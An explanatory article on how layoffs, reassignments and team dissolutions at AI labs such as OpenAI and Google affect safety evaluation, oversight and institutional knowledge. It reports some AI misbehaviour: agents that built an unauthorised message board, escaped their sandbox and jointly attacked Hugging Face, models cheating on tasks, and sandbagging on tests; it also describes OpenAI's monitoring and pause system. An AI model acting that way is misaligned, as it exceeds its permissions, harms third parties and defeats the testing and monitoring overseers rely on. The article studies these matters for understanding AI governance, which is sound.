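# Layoffs, reorganisations and the loss of safety staff at AI labs

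## Safety staff, reorganisations and institutional knowledge: the basics

Safety staff at an artificial intelligence (AI) company are people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce harm from the company's models, whatever their team is called. Many work at *frontier labs*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. These labs have repeatedly cut, moved or dissolved safety teams, and many safety staff have resigned or lost their jobs.

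Observers disagree about how much harm this does, and imprecise wording makes the disagreement worse. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this. But as Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI preparedness team*, neither side disputed that senior people in existing teams were now responsible for the team's work.

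### What safety staff do

Much of the work follows a *safety framework*, a lab's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given level of risk. The non-profit evaluator METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counted twelve developers with such rules. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework.

The best-known task is the *dangerous-capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in their thousands, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Staff start with a threat model, which describes who might do what with the model's help, and set a threshold of ability at which the threat becomes serious. A model reaches OpenAI's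 "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat.

Evaluators then run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker would also look for a way around the refusals. They use the model's strongest settings and the best tools available. The biological tests cover five stages: forming the idea, then acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing an agent. They include practical questions, such as what to do when a laboratory process fails. If the automated scores leave doubt, the lab can ask outside experts to probe the model or commission studies in a working laboratory. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google's staff also allow for tests that underestimate a model. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*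 (2026), they set an alert slightly below each critical level so that a model does not reach that level between two rounds of tests.

These judgements can come quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, describes one about an unreleased model called Astra. Internal results had come in over the previous few days, and experts had given their assessments. The night before the announcement, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, the higher of its two levels, which requires safeguards while a model is still in development.

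Other safety staff change how the model behaves. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter hazardous material out of its training data, and attack it with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its refusals) so they can train it to resist them. After release, staff watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. Some risks hardly show up before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, argues that monitoring after release addresses political influence campaigns better than testing beforehand.

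Large labs divide these tasks among several teams. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a preparedness team that forecast and measured catastrophic risks, research teams that worked to make models reliable and obedient to human intent, and platform safety teams that wrote the usage rules, enforced them and passed what they learned back to the others. Cuts to any one of these teams can therefore leave another with less information.

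Safety staff also write most of the *system card*, the safety report that a lab publishes with a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, covered biological risk through attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, automated tests, and two uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training to make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts. The staff who ran the tests know how close that judgement was, while readers of the card see only the verdict and some of the evidence.

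### Who decides on a release

Safety staff advise on releases and seldom have the last word. At OpenAI, evaluators' results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from several departments, which may recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may go ahead without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may reappoint some of them for continuity of knowledge and experience.

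Anthropic gives a safety post more formal authority. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has internal experts assess the risks and draft a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision together. Google's framework does not name an officer or body that decides, though Google (2026) elsewhere describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases.

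Advice can still have a great deal of influence. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the duties included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed further safeguards or limits on its deployment. But the person who runs a test usually has no veto, so they depend on a decision-maker to read the result, believe it and be willing to accept a delay.

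### The four stores of institutional knowledge

*Institutional knowledge* is what an organisation can do because of what its people know and what its records and routines preserve. A safety team's institutional knowledge consists of its written records and code, its tacit knowledge, its knowledge of whom to ask, and its standing to stop or delay a release. Ines, a hypothetical evaluator, has run the biological-risk test at a frontier lab for three years.

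Her written records and code include the test questions, the program that gives them to the model and grades the answers, the scores of every earlier model, and a memo on why the lab chose a particular score as its alarm threshold. Anyone with access can rerun the test the day after Ines leaves. Good records also preserve reasoning. OpenAI, for instance, commits to documenting why it accepts a model's remaining risk and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail, so that a successor with the document knows when to reconsider the decision.

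*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that its holder has not written down and may be unable to write down fully. One spring, a new model scores lower on Ines's test than the previous model did. Ines doubts this apparently good news and reads forty transcripts. She finds that the model keeps hitting a length limit halfway through the long laboratory protocols, so the grading program marks good answers as failures. When she raises the limit, the score rises past the alarm threshold. Ines can add a line about length limits to the manual that afternoon, but it is harder to write down what made her open the transcripts. A successor who followed the manual exactly would have reported the low score.

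Knowing whom to ask is a separate kind of institutional knowledge, because Ines relies on much that only other people know. She is not a virologist, but she knows one at a university who can tell her within the hour whether an odd-looking answer would work in a lab. She also knows which engineer can supply a copy of the model that does not refuse. A successor could find both names in an old email but might still wait a week for a reply.

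Ines also has standing at the lab. When she writes that the biology result is not ready, the launch manager moves the date by four days. Part of her standing comes from her post, because the lab's rules require her report before the release review. She earned the rest by being right about the length limit and raising no false alarms since. A successor would take over the post on the first day but need perhaps a year to build the same reputation. Even the formal authority can be lost if a reorganisation removes the post. OpenAI lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to its governance framework; if a lab abolished a post like that, nobody would hold that post's right until someone rewrote the document.

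### Five events that news reports run together

A *layoff* ends a job because the employer no longer wants the post, not because of the person's conduct. If the lab lays Ines off, it loses both the person who looks after the test and the post she held. Her files stay, but keeping her know-how depends on the *handover*, the passing of duties, records and know-how from a leaver to a successor, and after a layoff there may be no successor. If the lab also closes her accounts the same morning, she cannot explain the files. Her say over releases disappears unless a manager gives it to someone else.

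A *dismissal for cause* ends a job because of alleged misconduct. The lab still wants the post and can fill it, so the post keeps its formal authority. But there will probably be no handover, because an employer who suspects Ines of leaking documents is unlikely to let her spend two weeks sorting them. Her colleagues may begin to doubt her old results. They may also keep their own objections quiet if they come to think she was really fired for objecting.

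In a *resignation*, the employee chooses to leave. Ines can work out her notice, sit beside her successor for one full run of the test and introduce them to the virologist. A resignation leaves more room for a good handover than the other kinds of departure, but it doesn't guarantee one, because people also resign in anger or because a manager has made it clear that they should. The lab keeps her post but loses the trust she had built up. If she resigns over a release, her colleagues learn what she thought of it, but she loses her say in the next one.

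*Reassignment* moves a person to other work at the same lab. Suppose Ines now checks the quality of the model's medical advice. Her successor on the biology test can still ask her about that strange low score, which wouldn't be possible if she had left the lab. But her knowledge becomes outdated as the models and the test change, and her new manager decides how many hours she may spend on her old job. She also loses her authority over the test's result on the day she moves.

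The last event is the dissolution of a team whose members keep their jobs. Ines may run the same test at the same desk but report to somebody new. She used to belong to a *separate safety team*, a unit that does safety work under its own head, apart from the teams that build models. Now she is one of the *embedded safety staff*, who work in research or product teams and report through them. At first each person still knows what they knew before, but the team's shared knowledge may be lost. For instance, the team may have met every week, and the cyberattack tester would mention there that the new model had begun to recognise tests. The route for an objection changes too. Ines may hear about a change to the model sooner and talk an engineer out of it over lunch, but her warnings may also go to the manager whose launch they would delay.

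A *reorganisation* is any change in teams or reporting lines, with or without job losses, and one announcement can contain several of these events. A lab might dissolve a team of twelve, embed nine of its members in other teams, lay off three, and lose the team's head to a resignation the following week. A headline saying the lab has "cut its safety team" would be partly true but would give a poor idea of what the lab can no longer do.

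### Counting departures, and the contracts of people who leave

Researchers who count such moves use three figures. The *retention rate* is the share of a group of hires still employed after a stated time. If a lab hires ten people and eight are still there two years later, its two-year retention rate is 80%. *Attrition* is the share of staff who leave in a stated period, for any reason. The *arrivals-to-departures ratio* is the number of people hired divided by the number who left in the same period. A lab that starts the year with 50 safety staff, hires 20 and loses 5 has 10% attrition, measured against the opening headcount, and an arrivals-to-departures ratio of 4 to 1.

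Both of those last numbers look healthy, but they would be the same if the five people who left had written all the tests. Fast hiring makes the ratio in particular look better than it should. Attrition combines layoffs with resignations, and none of the three figures reflects reassignments, so an evaluator whom the lab has moved to product work still counts as retained.

Contracts affect how former employees can use what they know. A *non-disparagement clause* bars them from criticising the employer, so it can keep a warning from the public. A *non-compete clause* bars them from working for a rival for a time, which protects the old employer's secrets but also delays the spread of safety methods to other labs.

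People hold four competing views of these changes. The first is that losing safety staff weakens safety, because the people who leave take know-how and standing that written records can't replace. The second is that moving safety staff within a lab does no harm and can help, since the lab keeps their knowledge and brings it closer to the people who build the models. The third is that smaller organisations work better because fewer layers separate the person who notices a problem from the person who can fix it. The fourth is that people who leave spread knowledge, taking safety methods to rival labs, governments and non-profits that would otherwise have to work them out alone.

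## The view that losing safety staff weakens safety work

Most of the people who hold this view have done safety work at a frontier lab, usually OpenAI. They argue that safety teams there had to compete with product teams for computing power and time, and usually lost. Their main example is OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. David Robinson, who oversaw the company's launch safety reports, gave them another example when he resigned in October 2026.

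### Superalignment and the 20% promise

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems follow human intent. The team was to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said that OpenAI had no way to control such a system, because its methods relied on people being able to supervise the AI. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

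The plan was to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast computing power to have it do much of the research. The team first needed a way to train this system on tasks too hard for people to grade, so other AI systems would help with the grading. It also needed methods for finding bad behaviour in the trained system. To test those methods, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether the methods detected them.

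This work needed a great many chips, so OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported that Leike called this "not a small amount".

A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the promised 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. If it meant 20% in each of the four years, it had to provide about 17 units over the ten months that the team existed. If it meant 5% a year, it had to provide about 4, and if it meant 1% or 2% a year at first and the bulk in the fourth year, less than 2. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to the problem Superalignment was working on, and expected many other teams to contribute.

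In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman the news. After the staff rebelled, Altman returned and Sutskever left the board. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never came back to work and had no further role in directing Superalignment. The team still published a paper that December on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

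OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. Leike's last day was May 16, as Editor & Publisher reported, and the next day he gave his reasons for leaving in a series of posts. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of computing power. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) opens with his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

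Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work agreed Superalignment never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned Superalignment down. The shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

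Because the promise was vague, these figures alone can't prove that OpenAI broke it. If most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, little of it was due by then. The routine refusals are better evidence because they show how OpenAI ranked the work when the team made specific requests. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by describing a different approach to safety, with "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing of the models the company was building, and less theoretical work on how to make future models safe.

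OpenAI closed another team that October. Miles Brundage, the company's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years, and the newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a single AI system as smart as any person. Meyer (2024) explained in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team had advised OpenAI on how ready the company and the world were for such a system. Brundage himself said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He was judging the whole industry, so his statement is weaker evidence of neglect of safety at OpenAI in particular than Leike's.

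Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned earlier in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who thought mainly about AGI safety. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the best explanation for Superalignment's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. But Sutskever had also just tried to remove the chief executive, and his team may have ended partly because he had lost his place at the company. If so, safety work depends even more on particular people than Lawfare's explanation implies.

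### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson worked on the models that OpenAI was about to release, whereas Sutskever and Leike worked on AI that did not yet exist. He spent three and a half years at the company and led transparency work on its safety team, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

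Robinson criticises what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. Robinson calls this trial and error and writes that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. TechCrunch quoted Robinson's essay at length, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduced the passages.

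Suppose each launch has an independent 5% chance of a serious failure that nobody finds beforehand. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, and it rises with each further launch. A company can tolerate that while the failures are small. If the typical failure becomes ten times as harmful, the company has to make failures ten times rarer to keep the expected harm the same.

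His main example is that OpenAI's *agents* (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he asked readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleep and lock up hospitals' computer systems.

Robinson wants labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

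Those other people could teach a lab a lot about planning and backup systems, but probably less about AI itself. Engineers know many of the ways a reactor can fail, and can design each layer to stop one of them. But Robinson himself calls the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse", so he also asks for more research before companies build more capable systems.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He listed tighter security in research and testing environments, more work with outside evaluators, better live monitoring, and training that teaches models to do tasks responsibly, but he did not answer the complaint about staffing. Most of these improvements could reduce the harm Robinson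 describes, though they could also be further examples of the pattern he criticises, where OpenAI strengthens its safeguards after something has gone wrong.

### The argument step by step

Put together, the former employees' case runs as follows:

1. Safety work depends on particular people, whom a lab can't quickly replace.
2. The head of a safety team has bargaining power over computing time and release dates.
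3. Dissolving the team removes both the people and the bargaining power.
4. The safety staff who remain are too weak to resist commercial pressure.

If all four claims are true, a lab that loses its safety staff and dissolves their teams will release more dangerous models than it otherwise would. The case could still hold if the claim about irreplaceable people is exaggerated, because a lab might replace every researcher and still have nobody who can win an argument with the chief executive.

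#### Dependence on particular people

Robinson's career gives this claim some support. He oversaw a dozen safety reports and led the drafting of the rules behind them, so he presumably remembers many judgements that the published documents leave out. He also described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" after only three and a half years, which suggests that few of his colleagues remembered why OpenAI made its earlier decisions.

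Even so, not all of this knowledge was his alone. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who ran OpenAI's Preparedness team until he moved to other work in 2025, was also "really closely involved" in preparing the framework, according to a spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI published the new version that April even though Candela had stepped down. Robinson's complaint about missing expertise also counts against a strong form of the claim, because if OpenAI most needs people who have run reactors or airports, it could improve its safety work by hiring them, whoever else leaves.

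OpenAI chose to close its Superalignment team within days of the team's leaders leaving, so nobody found out whether the other 25 members could have carried on under a new head. The closure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that losing staff weakens safety work.

#### Bargaining power over computing time and release dates

The evidence about computing time is fairly good here. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough "political capital" to argue successfully for its share. Five of them said that the shortages got worse after the events of November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working. This is close to a before-and-after comparison, because the team lost its most powerful member while the rest of the team, its subject and the promise stayed the same.

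One source disagreed, saying that the team had faced the shortages from the start. Both accounts could be true if the shortages began early and later got worse. But if this source is right, even a co-founder who was chief scientist and sat on the board did not have enough influence to get the computing power that his company had publicly promised.

There is much less evidence about release dates. Kahn's report is about chips, and the Superalignment team did not make launch decisions. Obsolete listed other senior people who left OpenAI in 2024, including its alignment lead, John Schulman, and its safety lead, Lilian Weng, but the list can't show whether any of them had the power to delay a launch.

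In 2025 OpenAI said that it had consolidated all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. A committee with a fixed place in the release process can keep working after any one member resigns, so it may protect safety work better than one influential leader. But the company's leadership still appoints the committee's members and can overrule its advice.

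#### What dissolving a team removes

Superalignment's leaders, Sutskever and Leike, took their influence with them when they resigned, before OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, so at first it kept most of their knowledge. But the dissolution removed the post from which a new head could have rebuilt the leaders' influence. It also ended the team's claim on the quarterly computing budget, so former members would have to seek chips through groups with other priorities.

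It also changed which safety work OpenAI did. The company had created Superalignment in addition to its work on the safety of current models, and that work continued. But Altman and Brockman made clear in their reply that testing models under development would come before theoretical research on future ones. People who think such testing is the best way to learn about future systems may regard this as an improvement, while those who share the original team's belief that existing methods will fail with superintelligence will see a serious loss, even if every researcher stayed.

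#### Resistance to commercial pressure

In September 2026, Fortune described OpenAI and Anthropic as struggling to balance safety research against the need to win customers while both prepared to go public. On August 28, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them.

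But in the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, Constantin reported. The News International added that OpenAI had halted training of its most advanced models. This was two years after OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and after the 2026 changes that put safety under its research leadership. So a lab without those teams does not always give in to commercial pressure.

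It is harder to tell who deserves credit for the delay. The safety tests evidently worked, and someone at OpenAI acted on the results. But the company was also notifying more than 100 institutions about its agents' unauthorised activity, and AI executives had just met President Trump and signed a pledge to add safety controls. The public attention made it easier to delay the launch, because releasing another unsafe model would have been embarrassing. Robinson himself concluded that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies.

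His account also complicates the argument, because the safety staff were in a weak position before they left. He and his colleagues lacked the time to change the company while they were there, just as Superalignment lacked chips before its leaders resigned. In both cases, that weakness helped to drive them out. Their departure may have made things worse, but persuading everyone to stay would not have fixed the original problem.

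### Objections to relying on former employees

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who left, and critics point out that leavers are a self-selected group that underrepresents contented employees. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* noted that OpenAI's departing safety staff often blamed changes in its culture. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reported that William Saunders, a former member of Superalignment, told an interviewer he had not wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI". A dozen such complaints are weak evidence of what the average safety researcher thinks. Some of these people may have been a poor fit for the company and blamed it afterwards.

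The objection is sound when the evidence is an opinion about culture, but much weaker when the evidence is a claim that other people can check. Leike could have exaggerated how hard it was to get computing power, but Kahn found several others who described the same refusals. Some of them asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, which suggests that they had not left. The people who stay are also a selected group, with salaries and shares to protect, so their silence is poor evidence that they are satisfied.

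A more personal objection concerns money. Some commenters quoted by 凤凰网 joked that people in AI discover their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. One proposed that anyone who publishes a farewell citing their conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone.

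Wealth may explain why someone can afford to resign, but it doesn't make their account false. A person who no longer needs a salary has less reason to flatter an employer. Kokotajlo's case doesn't fit the accusation, since he gave up OpenAI shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a non-disparagement clause.

The proposed disclosure rule would still be useful, because different holdings create different incentives. A critic who has kept shares could lose money if the criticism hurts the company, which makes the criticism more credible. Someone who has sold all their shares doesn't face that risk, and someone who has moved to a competitor may even gain if the company is hurt.

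## The view that moving safety staff does no harm and can help

Executives who move safety staff usually present the change as an improvement, arguing that the company keeps everyone's knowledge and that the staff are closer to the people who can act on it. This describes some of the moves at OpenAI and Google fairly well. But Google has also moved safety staff away from its models, and OpenAI may have broken up the one team that studied all its most serious risks.

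### The case for sitting beside the model builders

Suppose Ines, the hypothetical evaluator, belongs to a separate team and receives each model after its training is complete. If she finds that a model cheats on its tasks, the lab must delay the release or publish a warning. If she instead works with the people who train the model, she can test a half-trained version, and they can change the exercises that taught it to cheat.

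Faster releases make this more important. If a full round of tests takes three weeks and the lab releases a model every twelve weeks, Ines has nine weeks to study the causes of any problems. With a release every four weeks, she has one. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar argument in a July 2026 memo to staff seen by Wired reporter Zeff. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

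Safety staff who work on training can also change a model, whereas evaluators who test it at the end can only report on it. In the week of Chen's memo, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 and disclosed that it misbehaved in worrying ways compared with earlier models. A disclosure warns users but doesn't change the behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the company was improving its reward models, the automated graders whose scores steer a model's training, so that they would better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. It was also applying its alignment methods at more stages of training.

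But a lab can do this without merging its teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who ran OpenAI's safety systems group before the merger, already worked on model alignment and rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules during training. So safety staff could already change OpenAI's models, and the merger could at most involve them sooner and more often.

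The labs also argue that safety should be everyone's duty. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and can report a suspected breach of the rules. But when everyone shares a duty, each person may expect somebody else to act.

OpenAI's new monitoring system reduces that danger by making a pause the default. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. Unless the teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. However, the researchers whose work would stop help judge whether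 the alarm is false, and OpenAI did not say in its announcement who decides if the teams disagree.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. This is perhaps the best argument for a merger, because a leader in charge of both research and safety can fund such a system from one budget, whereas Superalignment had to ask senior managers for chips and was often refused. But the same leader could also cut the monitoring without persuading anyone else.

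Meta had embedded its safety staff well before these changes. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team, moving most members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. This gave the staff daily contact with the people building Meta's AI products, but they no longer had a manager whose main job was to look for harm.

### OpenAI's changes from February to August 2026

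In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. The team's job was to keep the company's AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had moved the team's members to other roles. It made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist".

By the labs' reasoning, this change should have done little harm because the staff kept their jobs. But in July Achiam told colleagues that he was leaving, after nine years of safety research. According to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*, his resignation came four days before the news of Heidecke's. Achiam may have left for reasons unrelated to his change of job, but reassigning people keeps their knowledge at a lab only while they stay, and those who have lost their team may have less reason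 to stay.

The July reorganisation was much larger. Chen put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research who already led alignment, and made her vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke, who had joined in 2021 and led safety systems since 2024, then told staff he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese.

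Stan pointed out that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead twice in less than two years. The company would probably not have needed the second move if the first had brought safety and research close enough together. Each change also forces safety staff to earn the trust of new managers.

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the online newsletter aidatumpoint, observed that Glaese in turn reports to Chen. Glaese now answers for both the tests and the research. Suppose Jain wants two more weeks of tests and a research manager wants to launch. If Glaese sides with Jain, she must explain the delay to the head of research. Her experience in alignment should help her understand a warning better than most research managers would, but she also has a stronger reason to play it down than the head of a separate safety team.

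In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. In response, Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued that advances in the technology required "more robust" safeguards and that the changes would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

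Brockman also ran OpenAI's product teams and had just taken charge of its sales strategy. A source told Axios that he was assembling a leadership team to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). Brockman may want safer models, and he may know better than a safety researcher how to get a change made. But he also has a lot to lose from a late launch, so his assurance alone is not strong evidence that the new structure gives safety staff more influence.

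The reported anxiety among employees is not strong evidence against this view either. CTech repeated a source's remark to the Financial Times about "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ball". The source may have meant safety, but could equally have meant competition with Anthropic or the planned stock market listing.

### Whether the Preparedness team still exists

An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," in a statement printed by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

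The two sides agree on this division of work among senior people but not on whether those people still form a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change.

OpenAI could settle much of this by explaining whether the team has its own head below Jain and whether its members still assess each model together. It had hired a Head of Preparedness earlier in the year. OpenAI's governance framework from May 2026 lists that post separately from the Head of Safety Systems, and Engadget reported in July that the post still existed. The spokesperson's August statement, however, mentions only Jain and the leaders for each subject. The change may amount to little more than new reporting lines if a head of preparedness still brings the leaders' work together. But if each leader works only on one subject, the name "Preparedness team" now refers to several people who share a manager but don't work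 as a team.

The difference matters most for risks that don't fit within one subject. The three subjects in OpenAI's statement match the three categories that it tracks most closely under its Preparedness Framework. But the framework also lists five "research categories", for which OpenAI has promised to develop threat models and tests. These include *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, and undermining safeguards. Sandbagging could make both the biology and cyber results unreliable. OpenAI may well have somebody in charge of these categories, but its spokesperson did not name anyone.

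The list of risks to test for also changes. Obsolete noted that OpenAI's original framework focused on cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By 2025 OpenAI had removed persuasion and made AI self-improvement a tracked category. With the first version, OpenAI (2023) also set up a process for identifying unknown risks, alongside a dedicated Preparedness team. A specialist in pandemic viruses can run an excellent biology test and still miss a danger outside the existing categories.

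One example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. After failing to complete a task, about 1,200 agents built a message board, even though OpenAI had not enabled communication between them. Some found a way out of their *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to contain them, and posted it on the board. About 700 then joined a coordinated attack, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. A cyber specialist would study the flaw that let the agents out. The message board is just as important, but it is less clear which specialist would have been looking for it.

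Constantin objected that after the change "no single team now holds the whole picture". The worry is reasonable, but the Preparedness team still existed when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitoring at the time did not cover every training run in which models used tools. So having a single team did not ensure that somebody noticed how the risks were connected.

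Jain and the Safety Advisory Group can still look across all the subjects. The group reviews a report on each model's abilities and another on its safeguards, but these reports leave out most of what the evaluators saw. If the biology leader and the cyber leader each find an odd transcript and think it too minor to mention, the group won't learn that the two transcripts are alike. Regular meetings between the leaders could solve this problem with little effort, whether or not they are formally a team.

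### Google's moves in opposite directions

Early in 2024 Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, about 30 people who checked new AI products against the company's published principles. That April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in testing. He expected the changes to bring clearer accountability and a stronger "feedback loop between models, products, and users".

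The April move made practical sense because Pichai was also bringing all of Google's model-building teams together in DeepMind. Responsible AI staff who stayed in Research would have been in a division that no longer built the main models. Pichai also announced standard launch requirements for AI features. These can help embedded staff, who can point to a common rule and so depend less on their personal standing. But Pichai wanted the wider reorganisation to help Google work "better and faster", and a safety researcher who asks for a delay makes that harder.

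In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would replace Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, in running the lab, and would oversee the Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app. Neither man's message mentioned the responsibility staff. In early September, Google moved about 90 of them out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

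Besides writing policy papers, these staff tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect users, including psychologically. The Wall Street Journal saw an internal email and message board discussions about the move, and Blueprint for Free Speech, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, summarised the Journal's report.

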